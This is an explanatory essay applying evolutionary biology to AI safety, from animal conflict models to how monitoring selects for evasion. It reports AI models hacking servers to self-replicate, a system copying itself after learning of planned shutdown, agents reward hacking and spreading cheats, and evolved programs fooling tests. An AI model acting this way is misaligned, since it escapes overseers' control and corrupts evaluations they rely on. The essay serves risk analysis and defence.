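Animals of the same species often fight with restraint. The males of many snake species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but don't attack an opponent that turns away and exposes its side. Maynard Smith and Price (1973) showed in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* that selection on individuals can produce this restraint without foresight or fear of retaliation. Classical game theory assumes rational players, but in their version "natural selection replaces reason" (Maynard Smith, 1989, *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*).

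They used a computer to simulate 2,000 contests for each pairing of five fixed strategies. Three of the strategies are enough to show the result. A Hawk always fights dangerously, until it is badly hurt or its opponent leaves. A Mouse never fights dangerously and runs from any opponent that does. A Retaliator fights harmlessly unless its opponent fights dangerously, and then it does the same. A win added 60 points and a serious injury subtracted 100, where points represent reproductive success. The table gives the average score of the strategy on the left against the one at the top.

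| | Against Mouse | Against Hawk | Against Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 29.0 | 19.5 | 29.0 |
| Hawk | 80.0 | −19.5 | −18.1 |
| Retaliator | 29.0 | −22.3 | 29.0 |

A Hawk among Mice scores 80 while the Mice score 29, so Hawks spread. They can't take over completely, because a Mouse among Hawks does better than the Hawks. A Hawk among Retaliators scores −18.1 while the Retaliators score 29, so Hawks die out. Retaliation suppresses aggression here even though the simulated animals don't remember earlier contests or anticipate later ones.

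Maynard Smith and Price called a strategy evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can do better once most of the population uses it. Write E(A, B) for the average score of A against B. Strategy I is stable if, for every alternative J, either

E(I, I) > E(J, I)

or the two are equal and E(I, J) > E(J, J). The second condition deals with a newcomer that does just as well as the majority while it is rare. Such a newcomer must do worse than the majority in contests against its own kind, or it can become common by drift.

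By this strict test Retaliator has a weakness, because Retaliators and Mice all score 29 against each other and against their own kind. Maynard Smith and Price still count Retaliator as stable because no other strategy beats it, but Mice can become more common by chance. Once they exceed about 7% of the simulated population, a fourth strategy takes over, which retaliates but also attacks occasionally to see whether the opponent hits back. Retaliation therefore seems to need attackers to stay common, since a population can gradually lose it when nothing provokes it.

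Enforcement can also evolve inside a group. Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, asked how the first self-copying molecules could have formed cells, when a parasite that took from the group without contributing should have outbred the rest. His model gives each member a level z of competition for the group's resources, between 0 and 1, and writes Z for the group's average. A member's reproductive success is

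w = (z / Z)(1 − Z)

The first factor is the member's share, which grows as it competes harder. The second is what the group has left to share, which shrinks as all members compete harder. If r measures how closely related the members are, from 0 for strangers to 1 for identical copies, competition settles at Z = 1 − r, so self-restraint evolves only to the extent that members are related. With r at 0.25, the group wastes three quarters of its potential output.

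Frank then adds policing. Each member polices at some level a, at a cost of c for each unit, and the group's average level A is the fraction of competition that policing suppresses:

w = [A − ca + (1 − A)(z / Z)] × [1 − (1 − A)Z]

Policing begins to spread when c < 1 − r, where c is the fraction of its share that a member gives up per unit of policing, and 1 − r is the fraction of the group's output saved because its relatives tend to police too. At a relatedness r of 0.25, policing spreads even if a member gives up to three quarters of its share. Enforcement can therefore become established among distant relatives, where restraint alone achieves little. Frank (2003), in *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation*, gives the example of fair meiosis, in which each chromosome gets an equal chance of entering a sperm or egg cell. This removes the advantage of cheating without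 any need to catch cheats, because a chromosome that cannot improve its own odds can leave more copies only if the whole organism does well.

These models do blur the line. A population under reliable enforcement can end up behaving much as a population of calculating agents would.

### Threats and removals

Unlike an evolving population, a planner can respond to a threat before anyone carries it out. In a review of how diseases evolve, Ebert and Bull (2008) quote the biologist George Williams's remark that selection is "not a mechanism that can anticipate possible extinction". A threat that convinces a planner may never need carrying out, so successful deterrence can take little effort. Against a population, somebody has to carry out the removals in every generation. Maynard Smith and Price similarly conclude that animal threat displays with no force behind them would not be stable, because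 mutants that ignored them would lose nothing.

Suppose that breaking a rule, such as a limit on copying, lets a variant leave 10% more copies than variants that obey. In each generation, monitoring finds and removes 20% of the rule-breakers. Their number then changes by a factor of

1.10 × 0.80 = 0.88

The disobedient variants decline by 12% a generation while the obedient ones hold steady. If monitoring stops, the disobedient variants immediately go back to growing by 10% a generation. A planner, by contrast, might keep obeying for some time, out of caution or because it couldn't tell that monitoring had stopped.

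Now add a rule-breaker that is hard to detect. Hiding uses some of its resources, so its copying advantage is 8% instead of 10%, but monitoring removes only 5% of its kind:

1.08 × 0.95 = 1.026

Under monitoring, the number of evaders grows by 2.6% a generation. Without it, they would have lost ground to ordinary rule-breakers, because hiding slows reproduction. Enforcement has therefore selected for evasion. If the population starts with 990 ordinary rule-breakers and 10 evaders, after 20 generations there are about 77 ordinary rule-breakers and 17 evaders. The total has fallen by more than 90%, which an inspector might reasonably call a success. It reaches a low of about 34 around the fortieth generation, when most of the survivors are evaders, and then rises.

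Against a planner, a deterrer can make up for poor detection with a heavier penalty. This doesn't work against a population, because a variant cannot leave fewer than zero copies. Removal is therefore the heaviest penalty possible, and catching 5% of the evaders reduces their number by only 5%. The enforcer can increase the loss only by removing relatives too. If the discovery of one evader led to the removal of another from the same lineage, the loss would be about 10% and the growth factor about 0.97, so the evaders would decline. However, some harmless copies might also be removed. Stricter monitoring of the existing kind may not help at all, since removing 40% of ordinary rule-breakers instead of 20% makes no difference to the evaders if monitoring still misses 95% of them.

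Rule-breakers can also accumulate while every line of them is dying out. Cadotte proves that if an expanding authorised population keeps producing new rule-breakers, their expected total has no upper limit, even when monitoring removes unauthorised copies so fast that the average copy fails to replace itself. In the example, if 12 new ordinary rule-breakers appear each generation, their number settles at 100, where a 12% decline cancels the arrivals. If the authorised population doubles and the arrivals double with it, the number settles at 200. Checking only that each unauthorised line is shrinking would miss this growth.

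### Does retraining or deletion punish a model?

Punishment, as people ordinarily understand it, involves more than changing which variants survive. Hu and Rong argue in *Some[Body] Must Receive That Pain for Agent Accountability* that it needs a continuing agent to bear the consequences. Their opening case is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, while Uber faced no criminal liability. The software that had misclassified Herzberg as she crossed the road bore no consequences.

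Hu and Rong find that all four standard justifications for punishment require the punished agent to remain the same agent over time. Deterrence needs an agent that expects to bear the penalty later, and rehabilitation needs one that will retain the correction. Retribution makes sense only if the penalty falls on whoever did the act. Incapacitation, such as imprisonment, works only if the person confined is the one who would have offended again. Hu and Rong use "pain" to mean a signal that functions as a correction, and take no position on whether a machine could feel anything.

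They argue that such a signal can work only if an agent has a boundary that separates it from other things and a place where consequences accumulate. The agent must also turn a passing signal into a lasting change that alters what it does next. In their view, current AI agents meet none of these conditions. An agent is a bundle of model weights (the numbers that training adjusts), prompts, tools, memory and passwords, and its operators can copy, reset or replace any of these. Telling a model about its punishment only adds words to its context, and the effect ends when somebody deletes them.

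Retraining comes closer, because it changes later behaviour by changing the weights. Hu and Rong object that an older copy is unaffected and that further training may overwrite the change. How serious this is depends on who holds the copies. If one company runs every copy and replaces them all, the correction reaches everything in use, and the lineage resembles a continuing agent fairly closely. If the weights are public, the old copies stay in circulation, and if the corrected habit had helped the model spread, they will even spread faster than the corrected ones. In both cases the developers do most of the learning, because they notice the harm and decide what to change.

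Deleting an AI system incapacitates it only if no copy survives. Deleting every copy stops the harm but leaves nothing to learn from the experience. Hu and Rong make a related criticism of a plan to place AI systems inside specially designed companies, which would fail in the market if their AIs ran them badly. They write that "selection culls but does not teach", meaning that competition would eliminate bad companies without correcting the AIs that had run them.

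Punishment probably cannot work on something that has no intentions, but if removing harmful variants makes them rarer, people are better off whether or not anything has learned. Removal does have a narrower effect than punishment. Someone punished for one kind of fraud may give up other kinds as well, because they understand what the penalty was for. Removal acts only on the variants that a test picks out, and it reduces other faults only where those variants also happen to carry them.

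### The hazard of rewarding threats

Rewards also act on a population through selection. Anything that helps a variant leave more copies is a reward, whatever the giver intended, so giving resources to troublesome variants to placate them can make the trouble they cause more common.

In the contest table, the best response to a Hawk is to behave like a Mouse and leave immediately. But if animals reliably give way to Hawks, others benefit from looking like Hawks, and Maynard Smith and Price suggest that this may be why some threat displays resemble maniacal fury. Once most of the fury is bluff, selection favours animals that partly discount it. A signal that can't be faked avoids this problem. They give musth, a periodic state of aggression in male elephants, as a possible example. During musth, a dark fluid runs down the elephant's face and other elephants keep away.

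Suppose an operator gives extra computing time to AI agents that stall or make threats, and this lets them leave 5% more copies than the others. If 1% of the agents behave this way at the start, about 10% will after 50 generations and 57% after 100, even if the extra time quiets each agent that receives it. Paying ransoms encourages human kidnappers too, but they may give up once they believe that nobody will pay. Announcing a policy of refusal has no such effect on these agents, so the operator has to actually withhold the computing time. If the operator starts doing so after 100 generations, the agents lose their 5% advantage, but their share stays at about 57% unless making threats also reduces the number of copies they leave.

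The hazard applies only to payments that lead to more copies. Under Redwood Research's proposed deals, a foundation might spend money on a cause that an AI favours. That spending would neither reduce nor increase the threat from a population without goals. The hazard would return if the AI could use the money to run more copies of itself, or if developers kept using the models that produced requests for payment.

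### Steering pathogens toward mildness

The nearest biological counterpart to offering terms is the evolutionary biologist Paul Ewald's proposal to change the conditions in which diseases spread so that milder strains do best. Ewald describes the underlying trade-off in *Guarding against the most dangerous emerging pathogens* (1996). A strain that exploits its host more heavily usually produces more offspring, but a host too ill to get out of bed may infect fewer people.

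The simplest model counts the new infections that one case causes over its lifetime:

R₀ = β / (u + α)

Here β is the rate of transmission, α is the rate at which the infection kills its hosts, and u is their death rate from other causes, which we set at 1. Each infection with a mild strain (β = 2, α = 0.25) causes 1.6 new infections, compared with 2 for a moderate strain (β = 4, α = 1) and 1.5 for a severe one (β = 6, α = 3), so the moderate strain outcompetes the others. But suppose dirty water carries the disease away from bedridden patients and raises the severe strain's β to 10. Each severe infection then causes 2.5 new ones, and the severe strain takes over. Cleaning the water should return the advantage to the moderate strain.

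Cholera looked like a good test because the bacterium's toxin causes severe diarrhoea, which flushes competing microbes out of the gut and carries the bacterium into the water supply. In *Evolutionary Control of Infectious Disease*, Ewald, Sussman and colleagues examined strains from the epidemic that reached South America in 1991. In Brazil, strains from states with better access to clean water tended to produce less toxin. In Chile, where drinking water was relatively safe, toxin production fell between 1991 and 1998, and the later strains made between a tenth and a hundredth of the usual amount.

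This evidence is weak, as Ewald and colleagues partly acknowledge. The Chilean trend rests on eight strains, some Brazilian states contributed only one, and doctors may have collected the early samples mainly from severe cases. Ewald and colleagues also had no comparable series from a country where the water stayed dirty. Ewald later cited Ecuador as such a country, telling Zimmer (2003), who covered the dispute for *Science*, that only the virulent strains had prevailed there over six years.

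Ebert and Bull (2003), in *Challenging the trade-off model for the evolution of virulence*, predicted that management of this kind would fail, though they called their view conjectural. Their main objection is that the selection is indirect. Clean water changes how a disease spreads, and this affects its harmfulness only as far as the two are linked. If the link is weak, harmfulness may change in the right direction, but too little and too slowly to be useful. Vaccination has nearly eradicated polio, for instance, without any recognised decline in the virus's virulence. HIV seems to spread mostly in the months after infection, years before it kills, so the host's death does little to limit its spread. Laboratory experiments had often failed to produce the change that the trade-off model predicts, and most of the successful ones used extreme conditions or found only weak effects.

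Ewald told Zimmer that the critics had attacked a straw man by leaving out how a disease travels, which is central to his argument. Andrew Read, another specialist, also thought they were attacking an outdated view, but said nobody knew enough about any one disease to act on the theory. Ewald himself said some tests might need "billion-dollar experiments".

His more practical defence is that clean water and mosquito-proof houses prevent infections anyway, so the money is well spent even if the theory is wrong. That is a good argument for clean water, but not for measures whose value depends on steering evolution correctly, which can go wrong. Ebert and Bull's 2008 review cites experiments in which researchers injected parasites from one animal into the next and deliberately selected for lower virulence, yet virulence rose. Because the injections meant the parasites didn't have to spread by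 themselves, faster growth inside each animal no longer had its usual disadvantage. Mackinnon, Gandon and Read (2008), in *Virulence evolution in response to vaccination*, argue from malaria research that vaccines which slow a parasite's growth may also select for more harmful strains. *The Need for Evolutionarily Rational Disease Interventions* acknowledges the criticism that no human vaccination programme has clearly had this effect, but notes that the successful programmes mostly used vaccines that block infection altogether.

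Ebert and Bull propose selecting against the harm itself instead. The diphtheria bacterium has a harmless form and one that makes a toxin, which inflames the throat and probably helps the bacterium grow and spread. The vaccine makes people immune to the toxin but not to the bacterium, so a strain that makes the toxin no longer benefits from it. The harmful form became rarer after widespread vaccination. Like the rule-breakers, it returned when the pressure eased, as happened in the former Soviet Union when vaccination coverage fell.

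The simulated market of AI agents shows the same contrast between direct and indirect selection. Fines selected directly against wrong answers and made them rarer. Charging for length selected for short answers, a trait linked to wrong ones, and made wrong answers more common. To select directly against a harm, developers need a way to measure it, which is easy for wrong sums and much harder for deception.

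## Are today's AI systems shaped by natural selection?

Doctors' knowledge of bacteria helps AI developers only if selection shapes AI systems. Most researchers who have written on the question accept that some kind of selection does. They disagree about whether it is more like bacteria evolving resistance to penicillin in a hospital or like cattle breeding, where the farmer can stop breeding from a bad line.

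### Hendrycks's argument from competition

Dan Hendrycks, who later helped to propose MAIM, made the best-known case for concern in 2023. He argues that AI development will meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. There will be many different AI systems. New systems will resemble old ones, because developers reuse designs and data and imitate each other's products. Some systems will spread further than others, because companies and users adopt whatever works best for them.

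Hendrycks argues that competition then causes the harm. Companies and armies that hand decisions to AI will tend to beat slower rivals, so AI systems will gain autonomy even if few people think this wise. Among those systems, the less restrained will do better. Hendrycks compares an AI that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The second can do everything the first can, and can also commit profitable crimes that are hard to detect. Similarly, an AI that a business can't easily switch off will stay in use longer than one it can quickly drop.

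Hendrycks calls such traits selfish because they help an AI's design spread at other people's expense, whether or not the AI intends this. He concludes that a few careful developers can't solve the problem by themselves, since less careful ones would outcompete them.

### The domestication reply

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs differ, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders choose which dogs reproduce. Many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed or refused to breed dogs that attacked them. Selfishness therefore tends to follow not from the three conditions alone but from blind selection, in which nobody with foresight decides which variants reproduce. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of establishing selection in the broad sense and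 then drawing conclusions that require the blind kind.

If domestication means human control of reproduction, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated by the same standard, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. This doesn't make them safe. Breeders have produced vicious fighting dogs, and an army could control all copying of its AI systems while selecting them for killing efficiently.

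Boudry and Friederich also argue, following Godfrey-Smith, that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, variants differ by small random changes and inherit their traits from one or two parents. AI engineers make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from competitors, so lineages mix and, they say, selection weakens. This argument is weak for resistance, because borrowing between lineages can help resistance spread. Bacteria also acquire resistance genes from unrelated bacteria, and antibiotics then favour the cells that received them.

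Boudry and Friederich have a stronger case on markets. Air travel and nuclear power both became safer while companies competed, because passengers, regulators and courts punished accidents. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. So competition selects for recklessness only where it is profitable. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI can fail in many more ways than a nuclear reactor, and that engineers understand it much less well.

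They answer the second point by noting that dog and crop breeders knew nothing about genes for thousands of years and still mostly got what they wanted. Breeding sometimes went wrong, producing poisonous potato varieties. But people who eat a poisonous potato soon fall ill, so a farmer finds out quickly, whereas a fault in an AI system might appear only in circumstances that no test has covered.

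An AI that understood how people were selecting it might also pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument is nearly circular, because the AI would need selfish motives before it had any reason to pretend. That is a good answer for an AI that plans, but it doesn't cover the harmful variants that passed the safety test described earlier, which needed no motive to pass. Such variants would lead to growing selfishness only if the hidden trait strengthened over many generations without developers noticing, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

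### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that "evolvable AI" may emerge soon from current research. They define it, in the abstract reprinted by The Living Library, as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. Unlike Hendrycks, they don't claim that ordinary commercial competition already amounts to Darwinian evolution.

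Their best argument against the comparison with domestication is that AI has no single breeder. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can copy and alter it. The company may have selected for docility, but a platform that builds on the model may select for keeping users engaged, and a criminal may select for getting past filters. Later selection can therefore bring back traits that the company removed. Müller and his co-authors think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. They also expect AI to evolve faster than organisms do. As the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains, an AI system could pass on what it has learned and improve itself by design, without waiting for a useful mutation.

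In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that selection by many uncoordinated people is still artificial selection. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced the old crop varieties and animal breeds without a central plan, and they bred their animals for different traits because they wanted different things. Varied standards might also make AI systems less likely to all converge on one dangerous type. An AI that a company has selected to be addictive could do harm, as cigarettes do, but the harm would come from the company's desire for profit. Boudry adds that decades of selection for better chess programs have not made them harder to control, although chess programs have few abilities that would help them escape control.

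Boudry is right that selection isn't blind just because many people do the selecting. But for safety, the number of people selecting matters as much as their foresight. One company can withdraw a faulty line of models everywhere it runs, whereas ten thousand independent users of a published model would each have to notice the fault and decide to act, and some might keep the model because they like the fault.

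PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's argument as a commentary, and Müller and two colleagues replied in July. Besides arguing that tests may miss rare failures, they appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. They also worry that deceptive AI could gain influence over people and use it to obtain the ability to copy itself with heritable changes.

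Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that precaution also harms people, and cites the vitamin deficiency that followed from opposition to genetically modified rice. He also doubts that language models deceive in the biological sense. A moth whose wings mimic something else leaves more offspring if the mimicry works, but a deployed model's future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone. This argument seems to overlook that developers decide which models to keep partly by how they behave in tests, so a trait that misleads a test can affect copying. In his earlier essay, Boudry himself says that companies retrain models that show deceptive behaviour, which makes such behaviour a disadvantage, but only when the companies notice it.

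Both sides think that self-copying AI evolving in the open would be dangerous and that who controls reproduction is crucial. Boudry supports banning the release of self-replicating agents but finds it plausible that some will eventually get loose anyway, by accident or through malice. He expects a long contest that neither side finally wins, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Müller and his co-authors think that the collapse of human society is among the outcomes to plan for.

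They also disagree about how close the danger is. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) argues that current AI already meets the conditions for evolution, because people copy models, the models vary, and people reuse some of them because of how they perform. Current AI does meet Lewontin's conditions, but Boudry agrees, so this does little to settle the disagreement. Evidence about each ingredient of evolution without a breeder would do more to settle it.

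### Copying

Some AI systems can copy themselves in laboratory tests. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 AI systems, giving each ten attempts on machines it could access. Under the paper's strict standard, a system had to create a separate running copy, with the same abilities, that would survive if the original stopped. Eleven systems succeeded at least once. Larger models generally did better, with the success rate rising from 10% at 14 billion parameters (weights) to 70% at 123 billion.

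A year later, the research group Palisade Research tested models that had to gain access to a server themselves. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working copy of a model there. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models cannot access their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B, whose weights are public. The table excludes attempts in which the model refused.

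| Model | Released | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | | 16 of 48 | 33% |

Refusals greatly reduce copying. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 attempts, so only 7% of all its attempts produced a copy. But the rates were rising fast, and developers have released stronger models since these tests.

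The copies could make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after one initial instruction. But this was one successful run. Air and colleagues measured later steps separately with Qwen3.5-122B and found a success rate of 9% at the second step and 6% at the third.

A population grows only if each copy leaves more than one further copy, on average, before somebody removes it. That takes more than five attempts per copy at a success rate of 19%, and about 17 at 6%. Real targets would be harder, because the test servers had no defences and a known address, and few machines on the internet have the hardware to run such models. Air and colleagues showed that the chain is possible, but not that it could keep going outside the laboratory.

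The researchers also told the models to copy themselves. Pan and colleagues report cases, in a scenario they constructed, where a system copied itself without explicit instructions after learning that people meant to shut it down. The UK AI Security Institute, which Air and colleagues cite, saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as models' success rate on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

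The absence of a desire to copy is only partly reassuring, because an instruction to copy can persist down a lineage as a gene does, without any motive. In the chain of four machines, each copy received the original instruction along with the weights and passed both on. These experiments lacked inherited variation, however. Each new machine received the same model and instruction, so selection had little to act on.

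### Heredity and variation

Other experiments supply the variation. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with one coding agent and let it produce descendants by rewriting its own code. In each round, a program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent analyzes its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into its code, which creates a new agent. The new agent then takes a coding test. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive and can become a parent too.

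After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 20% for the original agent. On a second test, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Both inheritance and the archive helped, since results were worse when the original agent wrote every change and when each new agent had to build on the latest version. An early agent with a mediocre score could have excellent descendants if the program kept it and returned to it later.

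These agents meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution, but Zhang and colleagues decided how the program would choose parents. An agent's chance of being chosen rose roughly in proportion to its score and fell in proportion to the number of offspring it already had. An agent that scored 40% and had four offspring would be about as likely to be chosen as one that scored 20% and had two. The agents couldn't edit this rule, and the language model inside them never changed.

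Müller and his co-authors cite the system as a step toward an ecosystem scenario. Boudry calls it breeding because people chose the tests, and his is the better reading of this experiment.

Some other systems give agents more control over how they change. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of a whole lineage, much as a cattle breeder judges a bull by its calves.

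All this increases heritable variation, but an agent may control how its offspring differ while people still control which of them survive. Self-improvement is also different from reproduction, as *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* points out. The paper argues that computers could evolve to become humanity's successors only if they learned to replicate completely without human help while getting better at it.

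### Unequal copying that nobody chose

The best evidence about selection without a breeder comes from programs much simpler than any language model. In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which small programs copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for memory and processing time. Ray gave the programs no task or score, so fitness meant leaving more copies.

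Parasites soon appeared in Tierra. They were programs that had lost their own copying instructions and used a neighbour's, and they were quick to copy because they were shorter. Other programs evolved defences against them. None of the programs could want to cheat, yet Boudry reports that Tierra also produced parasites of parasites, deception and evolutionary arms races.

*Evolving AI* (2026) lists several such platforms, including Tierra and Avida, which lets experimenters reward chosen tasks. One of Avida's creators, Charles Ofria, once tried to stop his programs in Avida from evolving to copy themselves faster. He moved each new mutant into a separate test environment, measured its copying speed, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speed stayed level for a while, then began to rise again.

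The programs had evolved to respond to the test. Ofria had given them the same inputs in every test, and the surviving lineages stopped copying whenever they received those inputs. He then made the test inputs as random as those in the main environment. This helped but didn't solve the problem, because some programs began using the faster method only part of the time. A program that used it in half of its runs had an even chance of passing and had the advantage afterwards. This is a breeder scenario in which imperfect control selected for programs that could evade it, much as Müller and his co-authors warn.

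However, self-copying does not always lead to an arms race. *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* describes a simulation with no objective in which many populations kept a variety of lineages for 1,000 generations. In one long run, the population filled the available space and settled into stable colonies. Few new variants formed, and selection had little effect because few cells died to make room for others.

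It is uncertain how well these simulations apply to modern AI. Their programs could reproduce thousands of times in a closed world built for that purpose, whereas each copy of a large language model needs expensive hardware that someone owns. Computer viruses are closer to real conditions, but Boudry and Friederich note that most lack a source of new variation. A few do alter their own code. Neither side in the PNAS exchange identifies a population of modern AI agents that has reproduced outside a controlled setting, with inherited differences and without anyone choosing which ones survived.

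### Does imitation count as heredity?

AI agents can also acquire behaviour from each other without copying weights. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, registering the design and analysis in advance. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a passing score. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code to satisfy a particular test, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible.

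Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, and an automatic check labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one still cheated. The effect depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time.

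Vaid then placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours and nothing was labelled. One planted agent cheated in every round. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

In these experiments, the cheat itself reproduced, spreading between agents by imitation, much like an infection. Hendrycks counts imitation as a way for AI systems to pass on traits, and he is right in principle, since Lewontin's heredity condition requires only resemblance, whatever produces it. But the agents all had fixed weights, and none left more successors because it had cheated.

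Cheats varied in how well they spread. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 trials, but cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. Selection could build on that difference only if copies kept whatever made the original spread. Vaid reports that the cheating agents in his first experiment wrote original code, so they copied the idea rather than the text. Nobody has tested whether some versions of the idea keep spreading more readily than others as they pass from agent to agent.

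The trait also faded quickly. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved to a second problem. A staphylococcus carries its penicillinase to the next patient, but most of these agents stopped cheating once the record that had prompted it was gone. Imitation of this kind is therefore a weak form of heredity that lasts only as long as the record does.

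A longer-lived record could change that. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of AI agents working on mathematical proofs. The platform automatically saved accepted proofs to a shared library, and agents looking there for good technique found fraudulent proofs. One agent also saved its discovery in a memory meant for future runs. If later agents read that memory, cheat because of it and record the method again, the cheat can persist after the agents that used it have stopped running.

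Agents can also seem to pick up a behavior from each other when some of them already had it. In a separate 2026 incident, agents built by OpenAI followed suggestions that other agents had left on a message board. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may have drawn in agents that were already inclined to cheat, as well as spreading cheating to others.

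### What would show Darwinian evolution?

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking AI systems for five things:

- the ability to create new instances of themselves
- prompts, memories, tools or other features that persist from one instance to the next
- a way for those features to change
- some pressure that favours certain versions
- access to outside resources such as cloud computers

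These checks are meant to answer the question "Can this system become a lineage?" They would show that a system is able to evolve, but showing that it is evolving takes a different kind of evidence.

The plain test is whether inherited differences change which lineages leave descendants. A formula by George Price, Maynard Smith's co-author on animal conflict, makes this precise. Let z be 1 for an agent that has some trait and 0 for an agent that doesn't, so that the average of z is the share of agents with the trait. Let w be the number of successors an agent leaves, and let Δz be the difference between a successor and its parent, averaged over that parent's successors. Then

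change in average z = Cov(w, z) / average w + E(w × Δz) / average w

The first term measures whether agents with the trait leave more successors (Cov is covariance, the extent to which two quantities vary together). The second measures how the trait changes between parent and successor, for example through learning, retraining or imitation (E is the average over all parents).

Suppose 10 agents out of 100 cheat. If each cheater leaves two successors and every other agent leaves one, there will be 20 cheaters among 110 agents, or about 18%. The first term accounts for all of that rise. Now suppose that every agent leaves one successor, but eight of the honest ones learn to cheat by watching. The share again rises from 10% to 18%, but the second term accounts for all of it. The two percentages alone aren't enough to tell the cases apart.

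In Vaid's networks, every agent continued to the next round and none left extra copies, so the first term was zero and all the change came from imitation. In the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, bankrupt agents left no successors and profitable ones left several, so the first term was large and the selection was real, though the experimenters had designed it.

A positive first term does not prove selection, because a lineage can leave more descendants by luck. Suppose a company runs agents that copy themselves for large jobs, and one lineage carries a working note with an instruction to skip a safety check. After a month, that lineage has three times as many descendants as the others. The note may be the cause, or the lineage may have received the largest jobs. To find out, the company could add the note to other, randomly chosen lineages in an isolated test environment and give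 all the lineages there similar work. If those with the note reliably leave more descendants than those without it, and the descendants still carry the note, it is spreading by selection.

The records would also have to show who decided to copy the agents. If managers had approved each new batch because work got done sooner, the company would have been unknowingly breeding agents that skip safety checks, and it could stop. If the agents had multiplied on machines that nobody had assigned to them, this would be the first known case of the ecosystem scenario in modern AI.

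## Does combining safeguards stop resistance from emerging?

Doctors who expect resistance to one drug often give two or three together, a practice called combination therapy. A bacterium that resists one drug still dies from another, so only a bacterium that resists them all survives. AI developers layer safeguards for a similar reason, since a test may still catch a harmful variant that gets past a filter. Layering helps more when variants that can get past every safeguard are rarer.

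### The supply of resistant mutants

Let N be the number of bacteria in an infection, and u the chance that any one of them carries a mutation that resists the drug. The expected number of resistant bacteria is Nu. The chance that no bacterium is resistant is (1 − u)ᴺ, which is very close to exp(−Nu) when u is small, so the chance that at least one resistant bacterium already exists is

1 − exp(−Nu)

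With a billion bacteria and u at one in ten million, Nu is 100. The infection almost certainly contains resistant cells before treatment starts, and a single drug will select for them. If bacteria resist a second drug through a different, equally rare mutation, and the two mutations arise independently, the chance that one cell has both is u², or one in 100 trillion. The expected number of doubly resistant cells is then 0.00001, so about one such infection in 100,000 would contain any.

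This works only if doctors give the drugs together. If they start with one drug, the 100 bacteria that resist it can grow back to a billion, and about 100 of those will also carry the second mutation. Resistance to both drugs, which is very unlikely to arise in a single step, becomes likely when it can arise in two.

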